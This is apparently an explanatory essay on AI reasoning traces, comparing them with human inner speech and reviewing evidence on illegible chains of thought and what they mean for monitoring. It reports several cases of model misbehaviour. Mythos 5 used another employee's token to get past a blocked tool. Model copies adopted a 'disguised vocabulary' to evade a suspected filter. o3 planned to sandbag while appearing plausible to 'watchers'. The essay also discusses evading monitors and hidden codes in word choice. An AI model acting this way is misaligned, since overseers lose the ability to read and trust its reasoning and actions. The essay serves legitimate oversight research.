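The researchers had GPT-4.1 score each record from 0 to 2 on 28 features of reasoning, and adjusted the scores for length. Logical coherence averaged 1.81 when people got the answer right and 1.02 when they got it wrong. For models, the gap was only 0.18. People who were failing also commented on it more, with remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems." Models that were failing kept writing coherent text, although they checked individual steps much less than when they succeeded.

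In this study, the messier human records tended to come from thinking that had gone wrong. This counts against the argument that messy AI traces are fine because human thinking is messy.

Part of the human gap may come from low effort. The participants were paid volunteers recruited online and, judging by the average scores, were right only about 38 percent of the time. Someone who had lost interest would probably ramble and also get the answer wrong. GPT-4.1 may also have marked some people down for the broken grammar of automatically transcribed speech. Even so, the models' reasoning stayed coherent when they were wrong, so a reader can't count on it to sound confused when it fails.

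The models in these studies generally wrote fluent prose, so neither study compares human fragments with a clipped trace from a current model. But the studies do suggest that language models tend to write fluent prose unless something pushes them away from it. People produce fragments when they talk while thinking hard, so a fragment that is ordinary for a person departs from a model's usual style.

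### Children's private speech and GPT-4o

Private speech is a better comparison than think-aloud protocols in one respect, because people produce it without being asked. Psychologists have disagreed about its purpose. As Buckner recounts, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget saw it as a sign that young children don't yet understand how conversation works, and thought it led to no further development. Vygotsky thought children use it to direct their own attention and actions, for example by reciting a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying their shoes. If Vygotsky was right, private speech resembles a reasoning trace in that it helps with the task it accompanies.

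Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*, tested whether a language model's self-directed talk resembles children's. They used GPT-4o to see what self-talk a model would produce without being trained to write reasoning traces. In each of eight sessions, they told the model it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with building blocks and let it produce 20 short responses in a row. After removing the descriptions of actions, they had 509 utterances, such as "Ooo, blocky!"

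Two of the researchers sorted the utterances into ten categories from earlier research on children, including exclamations, plans, commands to oneself and descriptions of the surroundings. They then compared the share of utterances in each category with the shares in two studies of real children. One was a 2003 study of 32 children who built to a set goal with some guidance, and the other was a 2021 study of 18 children in Turkey who played freely.

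| Comparison of category shares | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the 2003 study | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o and the 2021 study | 0.93 |
| The two studies of children | 0.13 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the content of self-talk depends more on the kind of task than on whether the speaker is a child or a model. GPT-4o's scenario was open-ended, like the free play in the Turkish study, whereas the children in the 2003 study had a goal, which gave them different things to talk about. This explanation is reasonable, but the two studies of children also differed in country and date, and both were small.

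The 0.93 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on only ten pairs of numbers, and one extreme pair can have a large effect. Descriptions of the surroundings or task made up 48.8 percent of GPT-4o's utterances and were also very common among the Turkish children, so this category probably accounts for much of the correlation.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem, which they call the "prompt paradox". A model told to act as a small child alone with blocks may simply imitate the children in stories. To get around this, they asked an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, to recall lists of 100 to 300 items, without mentioning self-talk. It occasionally added phrases such as "as best you can", which never appeared with lists of seven items. They see a parallel with children, who talk to themselves more when a task is hard. But "as best you can" also sounds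 like a line from a worksheet, and a model that has lost its place in a long list might produce many kinds of stray text.

The study shows that a model can produce something like the content of children's self-talk when the scenario calls for it. But it provides little evidence about reasoning traces, because GPT-4o was not solving a problem and the ten categories mostly concern what an utterance is about or does, not whether it is a fragment or a full sentence.

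### Where the analogy breaks down

A reasoning trace is the text the model works from, whereas a description of inner speech is a report that someone gives later. If an engineer copies an unfinished trace and its prompt into a fresh run of the same model, the model will continue with essentially the same probabilities as before. A person who returns to yesterday's notes has lost much of what they were thinking. A trace is therefore a better record than any interview about inner speech, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it is an exact record only of the text and not of the computation behind it.

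Like people, models do much of their work without words. This similarity isn't reassuring, because in both cases the words can omit important thinking. But people can hold a wordless thought for as long as their memory allows, whereas a standard language model runs a fixed number of layers for each token. If a problem requires a long enough series of steps, some of the results have to pass through the text. This is a good reason to read traces on hard problems, although it is weaker if a model can run its layers repeatedly before writing anything.

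Models also learn language differently from people. Children learn it by talking with others, and in Vygotsky's theory inner speech grows out of those conversations. Language models learn mainly from writing by so many different people that Buckner calls them "agent smoothies". That writing includes notes and shorthand as well as polished prose, so a model can produce fragments by imitation. Those fragments can look identical to a person's, but people produce theirs because they can't think, remember and speak in full sentences all at once.

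Finally, at least when training rewards only the result, nobody corrects the way a model uses words in its trace. *Why Inner Speech Is Agentially Diminished*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that talking to oneself also removes the usual pressures to be clear, take turns and stay within social rules. But people use the same words with others all day. Someone who privately started using "Tuesday" to mean "probably" would soon confuse their colleagues, and would either stop or learn to keep the two meanings apart. Models get some correction too, since developers train them to write answers that people can understand, but it is uncertain how far this carries over to the trace.

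The same paper notes that much inner speech is involuntary and that some of it consists of distressing intrusive thoughts. An alarming sentence in someone's head is therefore poor evidence of what they want to do. One could make the same allowance for a stray sentence in a trace, but the model takes that sentence as input for every token that follows, so it could affect what the model does even if it began as noise.

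### Inventing notation and scribbling notes

Both sides drew on comparisons with people in a 2026 debate on the forum LessWrong about whether models will stop reasoning in human language as they take on harder problems. 1a3orn doubts they will, and asks readers to consider when inventing a new language would be the most efficient way to solve a problem. People designed the language Lojban to be less ambiguous than ordinary speech, but it has played no part in important scientific discoveries. People do invent notation, as with calculus, but they add it to a language they already have. 1a3orn also thinks models could fit much more information into English, since a good essay contains far more than a typical trace and people can still read it.

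This is a good argument against expecting an entirely alien language, but it is weaker as a prediction about training. A person has to invent a language deliberately, whereas training changes a model's use of words as a side effect of rewarding results. Other commenters pointed out that human languages also drift without anyone intending it, even though their speakers have to understand one another.

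Bronson Schoen, an AI safety researcher, replied that the worry is semantic drift, a gradual change in what a model uses its words to mean, and that nobody was predicting a language invented from nothing. Schoen compared some of the traces to notes typed quickly on a phone, in a personal shorthand that has developed over time and that probably nobody else could read. Schoen considers semantic drift the most likely way for traces to stop being useful as evidence of misbehaviour without the model trying to hide anything.

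Ericsson and Simon's 1980 paper cites older evidence for this comparison. In 1963 the psychologists Werner and Kaplan reported that when people describe something non-verbal for their own later use, they keep the description compact and refer to things in ways peculiar to themselves. When they describe it for someone else, they have to do extra work to find references that person will understand. Werner and Kaplan studied descriptions, not working notes, but the difference should apply to notes as well.

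1a3orn and Schoen also disagree about how far models' words have already drifted, which only evidence from traces can settle. But both could be right on the human comparison, because 1a3orn's argument is mainly about where the odd style comes from and Schoen's is about who can read it. A model could take all its shorthand from human writing and still produce traces that a monitor can't understand, just as a patient may not understand a doctor's notes even though they are in English.

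Even the example of calculus supports Schoen on this point. Its notation is readable today because mathematicians explained it to each other and taught it to their students. A model can get the right answer, and the reward, while using a new abbreviation in its trace that it never defines.

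## What do strange traces look like, and how common are they?

Strange reasoning traces range from clipped sentences that anyone could expand to long passages that hardly anyone could follow. There are many examples but few measurements of how common such text is, and the best measurements only show which models write more of it.

Many recent examples come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the tests the company ran before releasing them in June. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and most of the tests of its reasoning used Mythos 5.

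### From clipped sentences to gibberish

Mythos 5 can reason in plain prose. In one test as a coding agent, it had to submit code for review, but the usual tool was blocked for security reasons. It found another employee's access token, noted in its trace that using the token was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway. The wording is easy to follow and would alert a monitor.

The mildest kind of strangeness is telegraphic text, which drops articles, verbs or subjects. While checking whether someone had tampered with its experiment files, Mythos 5 wrote "Not worth more cycles", meaning the question didn't deserve more effort. People talk in much the same way when they think aloud while doing mental arithmetic.

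Improvised abbreviations are harder to understand. In the same trace, Mythos 5 wrote "bak" for a backup copy of a file, which anyone who had seen the files could work out. While solving a card puzzle during training, it wrote "t2-dug", which seems to mean that it had cleared the cards off the second column. A reader would have to check this against the puzzle to be sure.

Some traces mix languages. In the trace about tampering, Mythos 5 wrote ".bak证明 original dead=7", using the Chinese word 证明 (roughly "prove") in an English sentence. Anthropic describes this text as strange and "seemingly corrupted", but a monitor that reads both languages would still understand it to mean that the backup proves the original list had seven dead features. A subtraction earlier in the passage (1000 − 993 = 7) gives the same number.

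Ordinary words with private meanings are harder to detect because each word looks normal. The best-known examples come from OpenAI's o3 (2025), and 1a3orn quotes several from a paper on training models not to scheme. In one, o3 is considering deliberately doing badly on a task and writes, "we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests". 1a3orn thinks o3 is using "watchers" in a slightly unusual sense, to mean people who might read its trace, and that this could be an early step towards a private language.

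Commenters disagreed about how odd "watchers" is. One thought it sounded religious, like something a person might say about beings who can read minds. Another thought it meant only that somebody might be reading. The second interpretation seems sufficient, since anyone can understand the sentence without a glossary. "Vantage" in o3's "they vantage" is a better example of a word that has lost its usual meaning. It isn't normally a verb, and the surrounding text doesn't make clear what "they" are doing.

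The only published case in this group where a model appears to have changed its wording to avoid being understood comes from Mythos 5. Several copies of the model were accidentally given the same workspace while working on maths problems, and they began to shut down each other's processes. Some concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and causing the shutdowns, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". No filter was causing the shutdowns. Anthropic observed only one incident of this kind, but it shows that unusual vocabulary isn't always accidental.

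Repeated loops are stranger, because the words stop forming sentences. In one o3 trace, an intelligible remark about what testers might rely on turns into "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and similar words then repeat more than ten times. Another loop repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" until the model writes, "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back". It then returns to the question of whether it had deliberately underperformed and correctly concludes that it had.

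A loop can also consist of punctuation. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, found long runs of dots in traces from GPT-5 (2025). A commenter under 1a3orn's essay noticed that nearly every run contained 16 dots, which would make them useless for counting. However, METR had cut some of the dots to save space, so the published excerpts don't show exactly what the model wrote.

The most extreme passages are ones that almost nobody could follow. The card-puzzle trace reaches this point when hyphens join nearly all the words and rows of skull emojis mark dead ends. A typical fragment is "⟹-J♦-celling-DELAYED-till-after-chunk?!" Someone who knew the puzzle might decode this line, but the trace continues like this at length. It also contains telegraphic text, abbreviations, a German swear word and private terms such as "chunk", so an illegible passage may just be many mild oddities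 that come faster than a reader can work them out.

Individually, most of these features have some precedent in research on human inner speech, but no report in that research describes a person producing pages of such material while working on a problem.

### A comparison of 14 models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) evaluates the legibility of traces from 14 models. Three models, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ, often wrote illegible traces that mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters. Traces from Claude models were noticeably more legible.

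DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its trace in one language. If R1 still often wrote illegible text, such a reward evidently isn't enough to keep traces readable. A trace can be entirely in English and still be nonsense, as o3's loops were.

After an illegible trace, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ returned to coherent prose in their final answers, so someone who read only the answers couldn't tell that the reasoning was strange. This also suggests that the models could still write clearly. People do something similar when they turn private notes into a tidy email, although their notes are rarely random words.

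In the study, larger models tended to write less legible traces than smaller models trained in the same way, and traces became less legible as questions got harder. This is worrying because monitors would have the most trouble reading traces from capable models on difficult problems, where reading them matters most. But harder questions also tend to produce longer traces, so legibility may depend less on difficulty than on how long the model has been writing.

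Some readers have reported they couldn't reproduce the study's results. One possible reason is that many companies host openly available models with different software and settings, and a faulty setup can make a model that normally writes clearly produce gibberish. The finding about R1 and QwQ would be more secure if several groups reproduced it on systems known to work properly.

According to informal reports, illegible traces were common in 2025. The researcher Owain Evans asked in the comments on 1a3orn's essay whether only OpenAI's models had weird traces. Another commenter, Jozdien, who was finishing a paper on the subject, answered that R1 and Grok 4 had them too, and QwQ to a lesser extent. As far as Jozdien knew, only Anthropic's models did not have them.

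Such impressions can depend on the exact model version. Another commenter recalled that the original R1 became incoherent when it seemed distressed, and that an update a few months later did not, though its traces were still sometimes incomprehensible. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates why a result for "R1" may not hold for the next release under the same name.

It was unclear why Claude's traces looked so normal. Nathan Helm-Burger, also commenting on 1a3orn's essay, suspected that Anthropic was rewarding legible traces during training, or perhaps showing edited versions of them. Editing would undermine any comparison between companies, because outsiders can only score the text they receive. Anthropic's own tests avoid this problem, and by June 2026 the company was finding illegible text in Claude's traces too.

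### Mythos 5 in long attempts

Mythos 5's reasoning is "somewhat denser" and harder to interpret than that of Anthropic's earlier models, according to the company. The hard-to-interpret passages are usually dense, telegraphic or full of jargon, and rarely, they are almost completely illegible.

The worst examples come from the model's reinforcement learning. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of this training. Older Claude models summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers read some of the summaries and transcripts. The most notable finding was illegible reasoning, which appeared in a few kinds of task when the model worked for a long time.

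In those cases, the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. The card puzzle produced the strangest text and had the highest rate of it. Near the end of training, the model started the puzzle in understandable language, but in most episodes with long reasoning the text gradually became incomprehensible. A monitor that checked only the first page of a trace would miss the change.

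Mythos 5 typically switched back to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. The models in the 14-model study also returned to clear prose, but Mythos 5 could do so partway through a task. If the model uses tools often, a monitor regularly sees readable text near the actions that matter most. Readable passages are farther apart during a card puzzle, which the model can work on for a long time without acting.

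Some of the trace's style may also carry over into Mythos 5's ordinary messages. People who tried the model before its release complained of dense writing that was hard to follow in places, and said it volunteered fewer explanations of its work. These complaints were apparently about the messages it wrote to them.

Meta's researchers had already described a similar pattern in a model trained to write code. In a passage quoted under 1a3orn's essay, they report that gibberish usually declines early in reinforcement learning but can increase later, especially on long programming tasks, if some gibberish attempts succeed and training reinforces them. A developer who checks legibility only at the start of training could therefore miss a later increase.

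Anthropic found little sign of deceptive or highly surprising actions in the same review, and no clear evidence that the model had unexpected goals of its own. This is some reason to think the illegible text was harmless. But the reviewing models rated summaries, so they might well have missed anything important in an illegible passage.

### Why there is no overall rate

The examples can't show how common strange text is, because people chose them for being strange. Safety papers and essays include the o3 loops because they are so hard to read, and Anthropic calls its card-puzzle passage "an extreme example". Even the statement that the text became incomprehensible in "most" long episodes applies only to the task where the problem was worst.

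Anthropic's automated audit is better evidence. For each Claude model, another AI model runs about 2,900 sessions in simulated situations, ranging from ordinary use to deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour. A third model, the judge, scores the sessions on several dozen measures, most on a scale from 1 to 10. One measure is "illegible thinking", which Anthropic defines as "un-human-like thinking text that is difficult to follow".

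Mythos 5 scored clearly higher for illegible thinking than Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, the three earlier models in the comparison. This supports the claim that its traces were harder to read than theirs, because the same judge scored every model on the same scenarios, and nobody picked the transcripts for their style.

But an average score doesn't show what share of traces are illegible. A model could average 1.5 if half of its sessions scored 1 and half scored 2, so that many traces were slightly awkward and none was seriously illegible, or if 17 sessions out of 18 scored 1 and the other scored 10. A monitor would face very different problems in the two cases. Anthropic cautions that the scores depend heavily on the chosen scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models.

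The definition also combines two properties, being un-human-like and being hard to follow, that don't always occur together. A mathematician's notes are human but hard to follow, while a trace with one Chinese word in an English sentence may strike an English speaker as odd but be easy to understand. To decide what is "un-human-like", the judge also needs some idea of how human thinking looks when written down. People have poor intuitions about their own inner speech, and a model that learned from their writing may have inherited those intuitions.

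A judge from the same family of models could also be better than a person at reading Claude's shorthand, so the scores would understate how hard the traces are for human reviewers. The comparison between models could still be right if the judge had about the same advantage on every model's traces.

Finally, the audit probably misses some of the situations where strange text is most likely. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026), published in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists very long tasks among the audit's blind spots and notes that most sessions are in English. Mythos 5's text was at its worst late in long attempts, so ordinary audit sessions could make it look more legible than it is on such tasks. They would also provide limited evidence of how often the model mixes languages when the user isn't writing in English.

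### Is legibility rising or falling?

Anthropic's audits are the best evidence of a trend because they apply the same measure to successive models. The company changed the judge and added scenarios between June and September, so scores from the two audits aren't directly comparable, but the rankings within each audit are still informative.

| Audit | Judge | Sessions per model | Result for illegible thinking |
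|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview | About 2,900 | Mythos 5 clearly above Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5 | About 4,100 | Mythos 5.1 slightly above Opus 5, but below Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |

Legibility therefore fell noticeably with Mythos 5 and then partly recovered. Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, was the most legible of the four models in the September comparison, and Mythos 5.1 was only slightly worse. The two audits can't show whether either model is as legible as those before Mythos 5, because the September comparison didn't include them.

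The judge in September was Mythos 5, the model whose writing had caused concern in June. It rated its own traces as less legible than those of Mythos 5.1. This makes the improvement more believable, because one might expect Mythos 5 to find its own style unusually easy to read.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than earlier Fable and Mythos models. This is only weak evidence that their reasoning traces are clearer too, because it describes how the models write to people, and a model can write excellent answers after an unreadable trace, as R1 did.

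OpenAI's latest findings are about monitorability and don't show whether its traces are getting harder to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, better at controlling what it writes in its trace, and less likely to include incriminating information there. The company has seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

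Outsiders have even less evidence about Google's Gemini models. Helm-Burger remembered their traces as unusually normal, but only from before Google replaced them with summaries. Jozdien was willing to bet in October 2025 that Gemini's traces were strange too. Neither impression helps much in judging the current models.

Legibility and monitorability can also change in opposite directions. Mythos 5 wrote less legible traces than Mythos Preview, but in tests where a model tries to carry out a secret side task, it was generally worse at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its traces. Mythos 5.1 wrote more legible traces than Mythos 5, but in some of Anthropic's tests it was better at evading monitors than every other model. Both results come from tests that instruct the model to be secretive, so they measure how well it can evade monitors when asked. Even so, a developer that tracked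 only legibility would have considered Mythos 5 a setback and Mythos 5.1 an improvement.

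## Why do traces turn strange, and does the strange text do any work?

Nobody has established why reasoning traces turn strange, and there may be several causes. For a monitor, the cause matters less than whether the strange text contributes to the reasoning. A reader who skips "marinade" in an o3 trace misses a step in the argument if the word stands for one, but loses nothing if the word is left over from training and has no function.

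### Six possible causes

1a3orn lists six explanations, which can overlap.

The model may be developing a more efficient language. Words such as "watchers" would be an early sign, and eventually the model would reason in something no person can read. The new language would persist because the model solves problems better with it.

The odd words may instead be vestigial text, which training happened to reinforce although it does little or no work.

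The strange text may also help clear the context. A model that has written a lot about a failed approach can get stuck on it. A person who is stuck might go for a walk, but a model can only write more text, and a few hundred words of nonsense would push the failed approach further back in the context. This would fit the o3 trace in which the model loops, writes that it is going insane, and then reaches the right conclusion.

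The explanation that worries people most is that the model knows people read its traces and deliberately obscures them. 1a3orn finds this unlikely unless developers reward or penalize what the traces contain.

The wording may also drift at random without becoming more useful for solving problems, as the language of people isolated on an island would over four centuries.

Finally, two habits that each work well alone may conflict. A problem that triggers both then produces nonsense, much as a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge.

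These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | If someone removes the odd words | Another prediction |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | Performance falls a great deal | A few odd words are very common and most are rare, as in human languages |
| Vestigial text | Performance hardly changes | The odd words have little influence on the rest of the trace |
| Clearing the context | Performance falls somewhat | Odd words come in large blocks, and less often if the model can use tools |
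| Deliberate hiding | Performance falls if the words conceal reasoning the model needs | Odd words are more common when the model has reason to expect a reader |
| Random drift | Performance falls, but ordinary words would work just as well | Making the model use ordinary language costs nothing |
| Conflicting habits | Performance hardly changes | Odd words appear on unusual combinations of problems, and don't increase much during training |

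1a3orn predicts what removing the words would do for only three of the explanations: an efficient language, vestigial text and clearing the context. The other entries in that column are what the remaining explanations seem to imply.

Some of these predictions already look doubtful. o3 uses "marinade" slightly less often in alignment tests than in science puzzles, the opposite of what we would expect if it used the word to hide its thinking. Meta's report that gibberish can increase late in training is evidence against conflicting habits being the main cause. Random drift can't be the whole explanation if rewarding DeepSeek's R1 for using one language made it perform slightly worse. But that result doesn't show that R1 had invented something better than human language, because the reward would also discourage the kind of useful shorthand people write.

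AI agents occasionally hide their reasoning on purpose. Anthropic reports that some adopted a "disguised vocabulary" when they wrongly believed a filter was reading their reasoning. There is much less evidence that training taught o3 to hide. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026) speculates that OpenAI taught o3 to write obscurely by penalizing it for admitting to reward hacking. A commenter replied that OpenAI knew the danger of such training before it trained o3, and that monitors can still detect misbehaviour in o3's traces fairly well.

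People who expect an efficient private language sometimes point to how much information text could carry. A commenter under 1a3orn's essay notes that a model could call a plan firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart. Choosing one of eight words can convey three bits of information (2³ = 8), and a long trace contains many such choices. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning, so a model can distinguish a reasonable plan from a robust one by using the words correctly. A hidden code therefore seems unnecessary, though still possible.

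### How training reinforces a useless word

Training can produce vestigial text even though it is supposed to make a model better at its task. A reward for the final result can reinforce a word that contributed nothing to that result.

Suppose a model attempts a geometry problem eight times. The solution depends on finding that two triangles are similar. Whenever the model finds this, it has a 10 percent chance of writing "marinade" for no reason before it continues.

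1. The model notices the triangles in two attempts and solves the problem both times. By luck, one of the two traces contains "marinade". The other six attempts fail.
2. Two successes in eight again make each successful attempt worth +0.75 and each failure −0.25.
3. Training applies +0.75 to every token in the successful attempts. This makes the model more likely to notice similar triangles, as it should. It also reinforces "marinade", which appeared in half of the successes although the model had only a 10 percent chance of writing it.
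4. The next time the model notices similar triangles, it is a little more likely to write "marinade" as well.

There is also an 81 percent chance that neither successful trace contains the word, in which case training makes it slightly less likely. There is an 18 percent chance that exactly one does, and in the simplest version of this training the upward push is then four times as large as the downward one. Over many problems these effects cancel out, so training doesn't favour useless words in general. But a model has a very large vocabulary, and a few useless words will become more likely by chance.

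Once such a word becomes a habit, it is hard to remove. If it appears in all eight attempts, its total is 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0, so training does not reduce its use. Even a length penalty has no effect on the word until an attempt happens to leave it out.

Useless text could also become more common as a side effect of a useful change. Models tend to repeat themselves when they write at length. If training makes a model more likely to keep working on hard problems, the same changes might make it more prone to repetition.

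Many training methods also penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. This should limit drift, but another commenter on 1a3orn's essay suggests it can also preserve useless behaviour. A program trained this way to land a simulated spacecraft may keep firing the rockets after landing because it fired them at random before training.

### DeepSeek's shorthand saves nothing

Much of the strange text in traces is just clipped, and this clipping could be the start of a more efficient language. DeepSeek V3.2 is a good model to check because its developers used a length penalty and anyone can read its raw traces. 1a3orn gave it logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. A program can generate unlimited new puzzles of this kind, so the model is very unlikely to have seen these before.

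The traces did become terser as they went on. Early in a trace, the model wrote fairly complete sentences. Later it dropped verbs, used forms of "to be" less often, and left out spaces after commas. It also occasionally wrote a Chinese word such as 至少 ("at least"), although its training included a reward for keeping to one language.

The model also abbreviated the animals' names, but this often saved no tokens. A length penalty counts tokens, not letters, and common English words usually take only one.

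| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

One passage that used the abbreviations took 92 tokens. When 1a3orn wrote out the names in full, the same passage took 89.

The model seems more likely to be imitating people's notes than to have invented this shorthand to save tokens, since a shorthand invented for that purpose would have saved more. People often use abbreviations like "Dg" in notes because they save letters, and the model reproduces them even where they save no tokens. The length penalty may still have pushed the model towards writing like notes in general, since leaving out verbs does save tokens.

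The stray Chinese supports this explanation. In one trace, a model wrote 也不知到, which is meaningless, instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The final characters are both pronounced *dào*. People commonly type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing a character from a list, so it is easy to choose the wrong one. A language model doesn't type this way, so it probably learned the mistake from text written by people.

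This evidence is good but narrow. The token counts come from a few abbreviations and a short passage, all from one type of puzzle. They show where DeepSeek's shorthand probably came from, and 1a3orn found similar shorthand in several other openly available models. But the counts can't explain o3's "illusions marinade", which doesn't resemble anyone's notes. A model could also start with a human abbreviation and later use it to mean something else.

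### People expand under difficulty, while models shorten

The timing of the shorthand weakens the comparison with human inner speech. In Fernyhough's theory, people expand their normally condensed inner speech when a problem becomes difficult. If these traces were the models' equivalent of condensed inner speech, we would expect fragments on easy problems and full sentences on hard ones. Instead, DeepSeek's traces changed from sentences to fragments the longer the model worked, and so did Mythos 5's on the card puzzle.

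But some parts of a long attempt are easy. Near the end of a logic puzzle, a model may be checking the remaining cases one by one, and Fernyhough would expect condensed speech for such routine work. This explanation is less convincing for Mythos 5, which filled its card-puzzle trace with dead ends and a long scream.

Fernyhough's theory is also not a firm standard for comparison, because studies that sample people's inner experience have mostly found full sentences, even in undemanding moments. People and models also have different reasons to put their reasoning into full sentences. Saying a problem through in full may help a person remember its parts, and experiments that block inner speech suggest that inner speech helps people keep track. A model's earlier words remain in its input, so it has less need to repeat them, and a length penalty discourages repetition.

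The contrast therefore shows that the usual theory of why people condense their inner speech can't explain why models condense their traces, but it doesn't show that shortened traces are a bad sign. A monitor that relied on the theory would take terse text to mean that the problem was easy for the model, when it may well have been hard. Rough notes are again a better comparison, because someone who introduces an abbreviation on the first page will use it more on the fifth.

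### Is the text used, or its meaning?

If a model does worse when the strange text is removed, it was using the text, but not necessarily the text's meaning. Even a row of dots gives a model extra computation, which it could use for reasoning that never appears in the trace. The model is using the meaning if it also does worse when the text is replaced with other text.

Suppose a model gets 80 percent of problems right, and this falls to 60 percent when a researcher deletes 40 odd words from each trace. The model evidently uses the text. The researcher then puts 40 dots where the words were. If accuracy returns to 80 percent, the model needed only the extra length. If it stays at 60 percent but a plain English version of the words restores it, the model was using their meaning, and a reader could use it too. If only the original words restore accuracy, they may have a private meaning that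 the English version missed, or they may work as a cue, like the "math math math" that one of 1a3orn's readers chants.

Even simply deleting the odd words to see whether they matter can mislead. Jozdien, who wrote the study of 14 models' legibility, notes that removing words a model would normally write leaves it with an unfamiliar kind of text, and it might do worse for that reason alone. Jozdien guesses that the odd words are mostly vestigial but still help a little by giving the model more computation, so removing them would cause a small drop in performance.

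*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that accuracy fell by 53 percent when models had to answer from traces cut off at a legibility threshold. This suggests that the models used the removed text, but it can't show that they used its meaning, because the cut also shortened the traces.

Length may explain much of the apparent benefit of illegible text. In an informal experiment, another researcher gave Alibaba's QwQ complete traces and had it answer from them. QwQ was right more often when the traces were more illegible, but this advantage disappeared once the researcher controlled for length.

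The LessWrong user nostalgebraist suspected that the company hosting R1 for Jozdien's study had set it up badly. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different host, again asking 100 hard science questions three times each. The extremely illegible traces, about a fifth of the original sample, disappeared. Wrong answers also fell, from 40.3 to 28.8 percent. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, R1 was wrong 78 percent of the time with the original host and 48 percent with the new one.

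So R1 didn't need gibberish to solve these problems, and much of the gibberish probably came from a faulty setup. Jozdien found this convincing and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some claims, but added that illegible reasoning might be worse than clear reasoning and still better than none. nostalgebraist agreed, and had not tested what happens when R1 has to stop as soon as its trace becomes illegible. The 53 percent drop could therefore be real, although it may partly reflect how a damaged model behaves.

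Jozdien also collected 100 attempts at each of 100 questions to see whether clearer traces led to more correct answers. Overall, clarity and correctness were barely related. On many individual questions they were related, but clearer traces were correct more often on some of these questions and less often on others.

If a model relies on a private code, paraphrasing its trace should destroy the code. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), one model reworded another's reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. That is reassuring, but the traces were ordinary prose from before developers trained models heavily on outcomes. The evidence on strange text is weaker. According to Bronson Schoen, Jozdien's study found that paraphrasing the illegible sections sometimes restored performance. In those cases, the text had a meaning that another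 model could put into plain words.

**Filler tokens.** Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with runs of dots, and the model did no better than when it answered immediately. But models can learn to use meaningless dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small models to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Models that could write dots before answering did better than models that had to answer at once. The gap grew as the lists lengthened to 12 items, even though the models without dots had trained for five times as many steps. The models learned to use the dots only with carefully chosen training examples, so this may not happen easily in ordinary training.

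**Training on mismatched traces.** In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each maze came with a record of the search for its solution, but for some models, they paired each maze with the record from a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on the correct records, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Something that looks like a record of reasoning can therefore help a model without describing how it solved the problem. But small models trained only on mazes may be a poor guide to models that have learned what words mean from human writing.

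One user inserted "disclaim", "marinade" and "illusions", odd words that o3 itself favours, into a request for a sudoku puzzle. The summary of o3's reasoning didn't mention them. When the user inserted "glitch" and "quantum" instead, o3 commented on them. The user suggested that o3 treats its favourite odd words as padding.

A second user repeated the "glitch" request, and this time o3 barely reacted. It also mentioned near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce" and "sauce", only briefly and with confusion. Models see plenty of stray text in web pages and are usually right to ignore it. More importantly, o3 may treat a word differently in a user's request than in its own trace, so this experiment is very weak evidence about what the words do in the trace.

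The odd words in o3's traces don't all seem to work the same way. In one trace, o3 writes that a rule "overshadows user instruction", which plainly means that the rule takes priority. By contrast, 100 of the 114 appearances of "marinade" in one test are in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade", so it looks more like a verbal tic than a word with its own meaning.

Together, these experiments show that a model can benefit from text without using its meaning, but not how often this happens in current models. To find out, a researcher would have to edit the raw traces of a model such as o3 or Mythos 5 and let the model continue from the edited text, which most people outside the companies can't do.

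### Would the words drift anyway?

Schoen believes that outcome-based reinforcement learning leads to semantic drift unless developers act to prevent it. 1a3orn and nostalgebraist think that legibility depends more on a model's starting point and on how well its developers train it.

Schoen's best evidence comes from o3. For OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 from successive points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training went on, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to mean whatever might be checking or scoring it from outside the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many traces by hand to notice this, because the words fit naturally into sentences.

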